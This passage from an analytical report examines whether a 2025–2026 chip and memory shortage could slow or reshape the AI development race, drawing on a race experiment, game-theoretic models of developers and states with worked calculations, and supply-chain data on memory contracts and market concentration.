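The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had participants recruited online play a version of this game in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

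A player's risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited, in 172 pairs, and covered 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

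Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe in roughly 56% of decisions whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. In the group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe more often, in 64% of decisions.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were instead more likely to choose it again when they were further ahead.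 A simpler analysis that did not separate players by previous choices found no clear effect of position.

The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice much better than the player's position in the race did. After a round in which the player had chosen Safe and the rival Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 83% higher than after a round in which both had chosen Safe (p = 0.002).

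No outside shock set players back in this experiment. They fell behind mostly because they had chosen Safe while their rival chose Unsafe, so the study can't separate the effect of being behind from everything else about those players and pairs. The rules also gave players with no hope of winning a reason to choose Unsafe, because it earned them more and carried no risk of a setback.

The common-factor argument is also limited because the game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that the maximum risk is 60% and that each player must choose once and for all between always Safe and always Unsafe. Two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players 27 each. If one plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the safe player can expect 5 and the unsafe player 49. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's choice, so both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria.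 An equal delay would preserve both equilibria, but it wouldn't determine which one the players return to. A pair stuck in the unsafe equilibrium could use the delay to move to the safe one.

However, this depends on limiting the players to two strategies. If a player can open with one Unsafe move and then copy the rival, that player finishes half a step ahead of an always-safe rival and wins with hardly any risk. The safe equilibrium then disappears at this level of risk. To get out of the bad equilibrium, the players would have to trust each other not to try that opening move.

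### If the delay is uneven

The predictions differ when a shock hits the weaker competitor harder and widens the gap. A wider gap makes the leader more cautious in Armstrong and colleagues' model and leads both sides to ease off in Harris and Vickers's. The experiment gives some reason to fear that the developer that has fallen further behind will take more risks instead. Much depends on what the loser has at stake. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins everyone, so a team that is far behind would rather let its rival win than gamble. In the experiment, the loser had nothing to lose by gambling. A struggling developer with customers and a reputation to protect is closer to the team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while one that is about to run out of money is closer to the loser in the experiment.

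A shock that hits the leader harder is more clearly dangerous. If the gap narrows without closing, Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts less safety, and Harris and Vickers's predicts more effort from both sides. If the leader drops into second place, it may take more risks to recover, though the evidence from the experiment is weak. If it then rushed out a poorly tested model, its rivals would see this and might act unsafely too, since a rival's unsafe move was the strongest predictor of unsafe play in the experiment.

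## Race models in which a delay can change behaviour

A delay that affects all developers equally leaves their behaviour unchanged only if nothing else advances while they wait. In some models, safety knowledge keeps growing during the delay, so the race is less dangerous when it resumes. In others, the reward for extra speed depends on how fast compute is growing, and a shortage changes that growth rate. Competitors may then behave differently when supply returns, though some of these changes make racing more attractive.

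### A safety threshold that keeps rising

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A firm's speed lies between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its total progress so far. The more capable firm sets the frontier. The safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1 as safety knowledge grows, so it gains on a firm that pauses and falls behind one that races.

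The danger depends on the distance *D* between the frontier and the threshold:

D = frontier capability − safety threshold

There is no danger while *D* is zero or negative. Above that threshold, both firms face a hazard λ, the probability per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm set the frontier. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the existing models are still too capable for current safety knowledge. The firms have to wait a time *D*/*g* for the threshold to rise to the level of those models.

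Each firm earns a continuous profit of e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), rather than racing to a finish line for a single prize. Because α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Consider two tied firms that are exactly at the threshold. If both "pace", advancing at speed *g* instead of racing, they avoid the hazard but their profits grow more slowly, by (1 − g)(α − β). Now consider a leader at the threshold whose rival races whatever happens. If the leader slows to *g* alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is a bigger sacrifice because the rival doesn't share it. These two costs are the boundaries in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem:

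| Hazard above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two boundaries | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing from every position |

The theorem covers strategies that respond only to the firms' current positions. When the hazard rises with distance, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

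In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms below the threshold race up to it and then move with it. Tied firms above the threshold pause only if they are close to it, because they would lose too much during a long wait. The effect of a shortage therefore depends on how close to the threshold it brings the firms.

### How long a halt has to last

Fudenberg and Koh don't model a supply shock, but its effect can be derived from their formulas. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 0.8 everywhere above the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The boundaries are then 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The hazard lies between them, so racing and pacing are both equilibria.

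For two tied firms, each path has the following value per unit of current profit:

racing forever = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 ÷ 2.8 = 0.357

pacing from the threshold = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)) = 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.400

pausing at distance D, then pacing = 0.263 + 0.137 × e^(−7.6 × D)

In the last formula, 0.263 is the value of staying paused forever, and the other term is the benefit of reaching safety, which shrinks as the wait gets longer. Pausing and racing are worth the same to tied firms when *D* is about 0.049. They prefer to pause when *D* is lower and to race when it is higher.

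Suppose the firms are at *D* = 0.10. Pausing is worth 0.327 and racing is worth 0.357, so they race. The frontier then moves further from the threshold, so they never have a reason to stop. Suppose instead that a surprise shortage freezes both firms' capabilities while safety research continues at its usual speed. Pausing becomes the better choice once *D* has fallen by about 0.051, which takes 0.051 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.10 units of time. If supply returns after that, the firms stay paused for roughly another 0.10 units, until the threshold reaches them, and then pace permanently.

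A halt half as long would leave them at *D* = 0.075, and they would go back to racing.

The wait from *D* = 0.10 to the threshold exposes the firms to a hazard of 0.8 for 0.2 units of time, which gives a 15% chance of disaster. If they raced forever, disaster would be certain and would come after 1.25 units of time on average.

These units have no fixed length in years. If the firms discount profits at 30% a year, *r* = 3 means that one unit is ten years, and the halt has to last about a year. At 10% a year, it would have to last about three years. A 24-month halt would therefore be long enough at the 30% rate but too short at 10%. The example also assumes modest profit growth for AI, since the model requires the discount rate to exceed the growth rate of profits when both firms race.

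The result also depends on capabilities standing still, which they might not do if researchers kept finding better algorithms for the chips they already had. A more general formula is:

length of halt needed = (D − cutoff) ÷ (speed of safety − speed of capability during the shortage)

If capability still advanced at a speed of 0.25 during the shortage, the shortage would have to last 0.20 units. At a speed of 0.4 it would have to last 0.51 units, and at 0.5 or more no shortage would be long enough. A shortage that halved the speed of safety research would have to last twice as long, even if capability did not advance at all.

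### The same halt with a different expectation

All of this assumes that the firms are playing the pacing equilibrium. In the racing equilibrium, each firm races at every position because it expects the other to do so, and no halt, however long, changes this. After the same halt, the same two firms could be at the same *D* of 0.049 and immediately start racing again. Even if the threshold overtook both of them during the halt, they would race up to it and then past it.

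If two firms are tied and only one pauses, the other still pushes the frontier forward, so the firm that paused loses profit without becoming any safer. A leader has more influence, but may still lose by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a leader slows until its rival catches up, after which both race again. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race.

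A lasting change can remove one of the equilibria. In the worked example, racing everywhere would stop being an equilibrium if safety research sped up permanently from 0.5 to above 0.6, and pacing would stop being one if it slowed permanently to below 0.2. A temporary shortage would have either effect only if it caused a lasting change, such as a safety field with many more researchers or one that had lost its funding. Faster safety research doesn't always rule out racing. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, and the risk is low enough, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

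Firms' patience also matters when the hazard rises with distance. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher discount rate favours racing, because the greatest dangers of a race come later and impatient firms give them less weight. A shock that made capital scarcer could therefore lower *D* but also make firms less willing to wait, by raising their discount rates.

### When the leader loses ground

In the pacing equilibrium, an uneven delay can change the leader's behaviour by changing the size of its lead. A firm that is behind always races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to let it. Under the formulas, a leader at the threshold in the earlier example will pace and wait for its rival if its lead is no more than about 0.17, and will race forever if its lead is larger.

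Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.25, and a shock stops the leader alone for 0.1 units of time. Its rival cuts the lead to 0.15. By then the threshold has also moved ahead of the leader, so the leader races until it reaches the threshold, then paces and lets its rival draw level. The shock has made the leader more cautious, because it loses less by giving up a small lead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a narrower gap makes the leader take fewer precautions. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams compete for a single victory, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms both continue to earn profits if there is no disaster. The effect of a shock that weakens the leader may therefore depend on whether the market can support several frontier developers or will go almost entirely to one.

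### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag *L* between developing a model and deploying it. Rivals see a capability only once the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to create profit and risk. A firm that has agreed to pace can therefore race in secret for a time *L* and build up a lead of (1 − g) × L before rivals notice.

In the middle range of hazards, the threat of a race keeps both firms pacing. Each firm paces until it sees its rival race, then races forever. The threat weakens as the lag grows, because a firm that cheats keeps its lead even after its rival reacts, so pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower boundary, and can survive any lag if the effective hazard is at or above the upper boundary.

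For the worked example, the formula for the maximum lag gives:

value of cheating = 0.435 − 0.078 × e^(−2.3 × L)

Cheating becomes as valuable as pacing, at 0.400, when *L* is about 0.35. With a longer lag, each firm would do better by cheating.

A chip shortage could lengthen the lag, because a company without enough chips to serve a new model to millions of customers might keep it in-house for longer and use it for research. The halt would then bring the firms closer to the threshold while making it harder for them to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten or remove the lag.

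### When compute stops growing

A shortage has a different effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan. The paper models a takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better models speed up research, so that with the same compute it is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start. The speed of research also grows with the square root of the compute it uses, so a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

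In the main scenario, compute doubles every six months. Racing labs put 50% of it into capability research and 5% into safety, and use the rest to serve customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months.

When compute is growing, a lab that does less research now makes up some of the lost time, because it reaches the later stages with more chips. If it halves its research share to 25%, its takeoff lasts 22.1 months, only about four months longer. If compute is frozen, the lab can't make up time this way.

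Gan doesn't calculate a freeze, but his equation for the arrival date makes it possible to do so. The compute that each lab has at the start, with half of it devoted to research, would take this long to do all the research in the takeoff:

(2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2 = 1.828 × 17.3 = 31.7 months

The table compares his scenario with a complete freeze and with a 24-month stop starting on the first day of the takeoff. The figures for the two shortages are derived from his equation.

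| Compute during the takeoff | Length at 50% research | Length at 25% research | Months saved by one more percentage point of research, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18.0 months | 22.1 months | 0.11 |
| Frozen for 24 months, then doubles every six months | 30.3 months | 37.6 months | 0.22 |
| Frozen throughout | 31.7 months | 44.8 months | 0.32 |

The 24-month stop delays the end of the takeoff by only about 12 months, because labs continue their research on the chips they have. The stop also doubles the time a lab saves by moving one more percentage point of its compute into research, and a complete freeze nearly triples it. So a lab that used 45% of its chips to serve customers while new ones were arriving might move some of them to research when deliveries stopped.

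Whether racing labs would actually choose more research is a separate question. Gan measures the "value of a month", which is how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay removes. A racing lab accepts the delay only if this value reaches a hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.50 from each lab ignoring the danger that its speed creates for the others, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be 0.25%.

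The hurdle is measured per month, so it stays the same when each point of research saves more months. The freeze does change the value of a month, because arriving earlier now means missing more safety learning, while arriving later means more time exposed to dangerous models. Finding out whether the research share rises or falls would require solving for the equilibrium again.

One of Gan's checks suggests that the share of compute racing labs put into research might fall. When he makes the full-speed takeoff last 36 months and keeps κ the same, the share is 33% instead of 50%. However, this check is a poor substitute for a freeze, because compute still grows 64-fold over those 36 months and he refits the safety and research parameters to the longer takeoff.

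The race model also leaves out the income from serving customers. A chip shortage would probably increase that income, since renting out chips or selling access to an AI model should pay better when chips are scarce. A lab that moved its chips into research would give up that income, and a lab with plenty of cash might be more willing to do so than one that depended on current sales.

### What would have to change in the contest

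In Gan's model, only differences between the labs' arrival dates affect their odds of winning, so delaying every lab equally changes no lab's chance. If the shortage delays only one of three otherwise evenly matched labs by a year, that lab's chance falls from 33% to about 17%.

A break would reduce racing more reliably if it lowered κ, the value of a head start. With κ at half its fitted level, labs put only 8% of their compute into research, the takeoff lasts 29.4 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. With κ at twice its fitted level, research takes up its maximum share of compute, 95%, and the probability rises to 81%. A shortage would lower κ if it taught customers to switch easily between models, but raise it if long contracts locked them in with whichever providers still had capacity.

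Investors' impatience matters much less in the calibration. Doubling the monthly discount rate from 0.25% to 0.50% would raise the hurdle only from 8.3% to 9.0%.

Stopping one lab reduces the risk of catastrophe less than slowing them all. If one of the three labs commits to almost no capability research, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. A common rule at the same research share would lower it to 6%. Gan's example is a voluntary commitment, but rivals might respond similarly to a lab that had lost its chip supply and could not catch up.

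Gan also considers an extreme form of openness in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. A slowdown in which laggards learned most of what the leader knew would be a step in that direction. The effect would last only if the labs kept sharing their findings once chips were available again.

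Gan presents these figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates of real risk. The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he chooses κ so that labs race at the assumed 50%. When he refits the model to a 25% probability, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, and the finding that the contest dominates impatience is weaker.

### States that learn while they wait

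Governments racing each other can also deploy a technology before they understand its risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which states can learn to make a technology safer by waiting. If the states are moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

A delay that preserves the gap between the leader and the laggard would give both sides time to learn without removing the laggard's reason to hold back. The laggard could lose that reason if the delay closed the gap, just when the leader was also short of chips. The result also covers a capable laggard only if the rivals are no more than moderately adversarial, and they might be much more hostile than that after a blockade meant to slow a rival's AI.

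*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, examines when two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state chooses once between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The paper sets the value of a safe win at 1 and calculates how bad losing control must be on that scale before a state prefers to pause.

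The paper's formulas produce two thresholds. Above the lower one, a mutual pause is stable because neither state gains by racing while the other pauses. Above the higher one, a mutual race is no longer stable because at least one state would rather pause even if its rival raced. Between them, both outcomes are stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The figures below are derived from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

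| Situation | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which a mutual race is no longer stable |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| One state leads by 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The winner's advantage is the variable that a slowdown could most plausibly raise or lower. It depends on how hostile the states are to each other and how quickly an AI lead becomes a military one. A long shortage in which both countries did well with existing models might lower it. A blockade would probably raise it, since each side would expect harsh treatment if its rival won.

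An uneven shock could change the capability gap. A smaller gap makes the leading state more willing to race and the lagging state more willing to pause. The lagging state is harder to persuade, so narrowing the gap makes a mutual pause easier until the two states are level. A shock that hurt the leader could therefore help diplomacy, provided the leader didn't blame its rival. This effect of narrowing the gap again differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result.

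The paper describes uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence can be built. In its formulas, however, one of the states always wins, and the uncertainty variable measures how much a lead or a shortcut affects which one. A shortage that left both governments unsure who could still train large models would fit that variable well, but a general loss of faith in AI would not, because the model has no outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence.

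If safety research during a break reduced the risk posed by racing from 15% to 5%, racing would seem more acceptable, so states would have to fear catastrophe more before they agreed to pause. But they would also be more willing to pause alone. In the model, a racing state gains speed by accepting risk, so a safer racer has a smaller advantage over a rival that pauses.

The last variable is the perceived cost of losing control. The paper argues that it is rising and cites expert statements, new government safety institutes and opinion polls, including a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Public concern is weak evidence of what leaders would do during a shortage. The replies from Washington and Beijing to Amodei's proposal suggest that officials still care most about the winner's advantage. The paper is also a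 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

The states in this model choose only once, so a delay matters only if it changes one of the variables. According to the paper, in a version with repeated choices, pausing would probably remain rational until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of the rival. If safety research made its easiest gains early in a chip shortage, the temptation to move first could return before the shortage ended.

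## Whether chip scarcity leaves fewer developers at the frontier, and which ones

A complete stop in deliveries would leave developers with roughly the chips they already had. In a partial shortage, factories keep shipping chips and suppliers choose who gets them, which can push one developer off the frontier or move another into first place. Having fewer developers may also slow the race, though race models give different results on how much the number of developers matters.

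### How suppliers ration scarce chips

Memory makers have sold much of their future output under long-term agreements that fix the volume and either fix the price or keep it within a range. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI companies and cloud providers are signing three- to five-year deals. Buyers that sign early have a claim on memory even if the shortage gets worse, while a developer founded next year will have to compete for the remaining supply.

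Prepayment favours buyers with cash. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* relays a report that suppliers want 25–30% of the purchase price up front, or a contribution to new factories. On a $10 billion order, a buyer would pay up to $3 billion before most of the memory arrives.

The deposit also makes it expensive to break the contract. A customer that has paid 30% still owes 70%, so leaving saves money only if the customer can buy the same memory elsewhere for less than 70% of the agreed price. In a fuller estimate, Goldman Sachs found that conventional memory prices would have to be 32–51% below its own forecasts before Samsung's customers gained by leaving, and 38–54% below before SK Hynix's customers did.

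These contracts could make it harder to slow down later, because a developer that wanted to pause would still have to take delivery or lose its deposit. It could use the new hardware to serve customers, but it could also use it to resume racing whenever it changed its mind.

Designing chips in-house helps with only some shortages. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, so they depend less on how Nvidia allocates its chips. Their chips still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and a shortage of either would delay them too.

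Whoever owns a data centre decides which developers can use it. Google owns the machines it trains its frontier models on, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on leases for much of their capacity. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, heard from several frontier developers that spring who feared they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the power, chips or leases they now needed.

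Suppliers also have reasons to prefer large customers. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Samsung had five-year agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing five more. eTeknix's *Samsung Has Reportedly Sold All Its DRAM for 2027* relays a Korean newspaper report of ten signed and ten in talks. The number of buyers with protected supply has therefore grown, but these buyers are companies that run data centres. A developer that rents its chips benefits only if the company it rents from has one of these agreements.

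### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Howell (2026) explains in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that demand for high-bandwidth memory caused the shortage, which then spread to other industries. Manufacturers gave priority to that memory and to the ordinary working memory, or DRAM, in AI servers, so supplies of DRAM for personal computers became tight. New factories take years to ease a shortage. A $13 billion SK Hynix plant should start production only in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

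Higher prices helped raise SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating profit to more than seven times. Figures in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) put operating profit at about 80% of revenue. The company also sold more chips and a larger share of expensive ones, so its growth overstates the rise in the price of any one chip.

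Makers of phones, computers and game consoles bore much of the cost. They had to accept thinner margins or raise prices, and some plan to put less storage in their devices. eTeknix reports that suppliers can meet only 60–70% of demand for conventional DRAM, even though high prices have already driven some buyers away.

Chinese cloud companies cut their planned orders of storage drives for 2027 because they had large inventories and could not get enough GPUs to expand their AI servers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The cuts reportedly exceeded the extra orders from North American cloud companies. Chinese companies also trimmed their purchases of server DRAM, but there North American buyers made up the difference, so the available memory was shifting towards companies that could also get accelerators.

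Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end differ by more than three years. Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports that Samsung expected the shortage to worsen in 2027 and persist through 2028. SK Hynix said in October that it could last through 2030. The American memory maker Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. But the bank BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to nearly balance by mid-2027, a year earlier than it previously forecast. Memory makers negotiating five-year contracts benefit if their customers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts deserve some scepticism.

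### Whether the number of frontier developers fell

Three companies make essentially all the high-bandwidth memory, while many more develop models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this difference with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. The last column shows 10,000 divided by the score, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

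| Layer, as of July 2026 | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations releasing frontier models (2025) | Not given | About 490 | 20 |
| Use of frontier models on the platform OpenRouter | 19% | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
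| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

American regulators treat a market as highly concentrated when its concentration index is above 1,800. By that standard, chip supply is very concentrated, but model development isn't. The index for developers stayed near 500 between 2023 and 2026, so it shows no wave of exits during the shortage.

However, that index would barely change if a leading developer dropped out, which is the kind of exit that matters most here. It counts released models, and its sample of "frontier" models is broad, with 164 in 2025 alone. If one of twenty developers with equal numbers of models disappeared, the score would rise only from 500 to 526, even if that developer had been one of the three best. The sample includes only 23 models for 2026, but that count stops in July and Akimitsu calls it provisional.

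Other evidence suggests that the large American developers survived. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, along with Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety as leading companies. This doesn't prove that they can still train leading models, but a developer that had given up on doing so would be unlikely to sign.

The clearest sign of strain was OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator, and use the compute elsewhere. Albergotti sees this as a benefit of scarcity, because it forces companies to concentrate on their most promising projects, but this opinion rests on a single example. The closure does show how a developer short of chips can give up a product to stay in the race.

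### Who could overtake whom

Companies with large installed stocks have the safest position in a shortage, but a follower with better supply contracts can still catch them. Suppose that a leader's compute is three months ahead of a rival's when both double every six months, which makes the lead half a doubling. In the shortage, the leader's compute doubles only every 12 months. The follower has secured more memory, so its compute doubles every eight. The follower draws level after:

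lead in doublings ÷ difference in doublings per month = 0.5 ÷ (1/8 − 1/12) = 12 months

After 24 months, the original follower is half a doubling ahead. If both developers then return to doubling every six months, it stays ahead. A temporary difference in supply can therefore permanently change which developer leads, at least in compute. The frontier American developers are close enough together for contract terms to have this effect.

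Better algorithms could also help a follower that has fewer chips. Chinese developers have had years of practice with limited hardware. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample, compared with 68 from American ones. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, drew about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, compared with 33% for American developers.

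These figures are weak evidence of who could train the next leading model. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models, and its users may care more about price than the average customer. Its data also omits people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, so a Chinese developer can win American users whose requests run on American chips. Epoch's average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models is a better guide to the frontier, and it shows China following closely with far less compute.

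The cancelled storage orders count against the idea that scarcity suits Chinese developers. If efficiency were enough, their cloud companies would have less trouble expanding without GPUs. A shortage could still help China's developers sell cheap models, because customers facing higher prices have more reason to accept a model a few months old. That would reduce the commercial value of being first, even if no American developer left the race.

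### Whether fewer competitors would race less

Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams raises the risk of disaster both when no team knows any capabilities and when every team knows all of them. In the second case, with full enmity and a maximum capability μ of 2, their formula gives a risk of 67% for five teams, 53% for three and 42% for two.

The number of teams matters here because it affects the likely gap between the leader and the runner-up. The average gap is 0.33 with five teams and 0.67 with two. For a given gap, the number of teams has no further effect. Suppose five developers have capabilities of 1.5, 1.4, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety level is the gap of 0.1 divided by the enmity of 0.5, which is 0.2. If a shortage eliminates the three weakest developers, the safety level is still 0.2. If it eliminates only the runner-up, the gap grows to 0.5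 and the leader can take complete precautions.

A shortage is more likely to eliminate the weakest developers, so this model gives little reason to expect a calmer race. In the model, having fewer teams can also increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skipping precautions, only weak teams take risks. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

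In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab's exit from the race has a much larger effect. Each remaining lab has fewer rivals to take the prize from, and it takes into account a larger share of the danger it creates. Both changes reduce the benefit that a month of delay must bring to be worthwhile for a lab.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
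|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These results assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. Gan also considers the case where each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger. In that case, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, only a little below the 8.3% for three. His other results imply that the two labs would put between 25% and 50% of their compute into research, and that the probability of catastrophe would be between 51% and 60%, down from 75%. Most of that drop comes from having one fewer lab creating danger, and the two remaining labs slow down by four months at most.

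Gan also keeps each lab's compute the same when the number of labs changes, so the survivors don't get a failed lab's chips. In a real shortage, somebody would quickly rent those chips. If the two survivors in the table split a third lab's chips and kept their research share at 11%, their takeoff would take about 25 months instead of 27.7, according to his equation for the arrival date. That is still much slower than a three-lab race, though the extra chips might lead them to choose a different share.

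Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make the opposite assumption in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, total spending on speed rises. So does the chance of catastrophe once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Consolidation should therefore move resources back towards safety.

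Their model also has a critical market size, a number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win. If a shortage brought the number of firms below this size, reaching AGI would again be worth something to them, and they would have more reason to protect its value.

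A shortage also leaves each firm with less compute, and the effect on safety changes at the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With many firms, they also make it more dangerous, but with few firms they may make it safer, because developers have enough resources for safety work alongside capability research. A chip shortage that reduced the field to two or three firms and then kept them short of compute could undo some of the benefit of having fewer rivals. UChicago News quotes Dziuda suggesting a policy of limiting the number of competitors and then giving them enough resources for both kinds of work.

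### Two survivors of equal strength

The outcome is hardest to predict if scarcity leaves two developers with similar capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information model, developers with equal capabilities take no precautions. In Gan's model, two labs race more slowly than three, but still much faster than under a common rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two tied firms might both pause if they are close enough to the safety threshold and each expects the other to pause.

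That expectation is hard to maintain if the firms can't see each other's work. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If monitoring is imperfect, the firms enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that its rivals will give up first. Having only one rival should make monitoring easier, but it also means that a firm has only one competitor to outlast.

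*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win when they discover they are close. Supply contracts reveal some of this information, since a company that announces five years of memory purchases tells its rivals roughly how fast it can grow. During a shortage, that could lead a distant follower to give up and two close rivals to hurry.

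Counting developers in only one country may also understate how many are at the frontier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* asks how much China would speed up if the United States combined its efforts. If a chip shortage led two American developers to merge, the Chinese developers would remain, and they might treat the merged company as a national project.

Having too few firms can itself be a problem. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may delay entering a risky market so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments instead of running their own, which leaves the industry with fewer entrants than would maximise its joint profits. They also find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. Developers that survive a chip shortage could face this risk if they rely on the same chips and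 copy the same efficient methods.

### Telling a real exit from a high price

High chip prices are weak evidence that developers are leaving the frontier, since prices in 2026 were high partly because so many developers were still buying. Akimitsu's rule is that a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Suppose memory accounts for 30% of an accelerator's cost and the price of memory doubles. An accelerator of the same design then costs about 30% more, and a fixed budget buys 23% fewer of them. For a developer whose compute normally doubles every six months, having 23% less compute is a setback of a little over two months.

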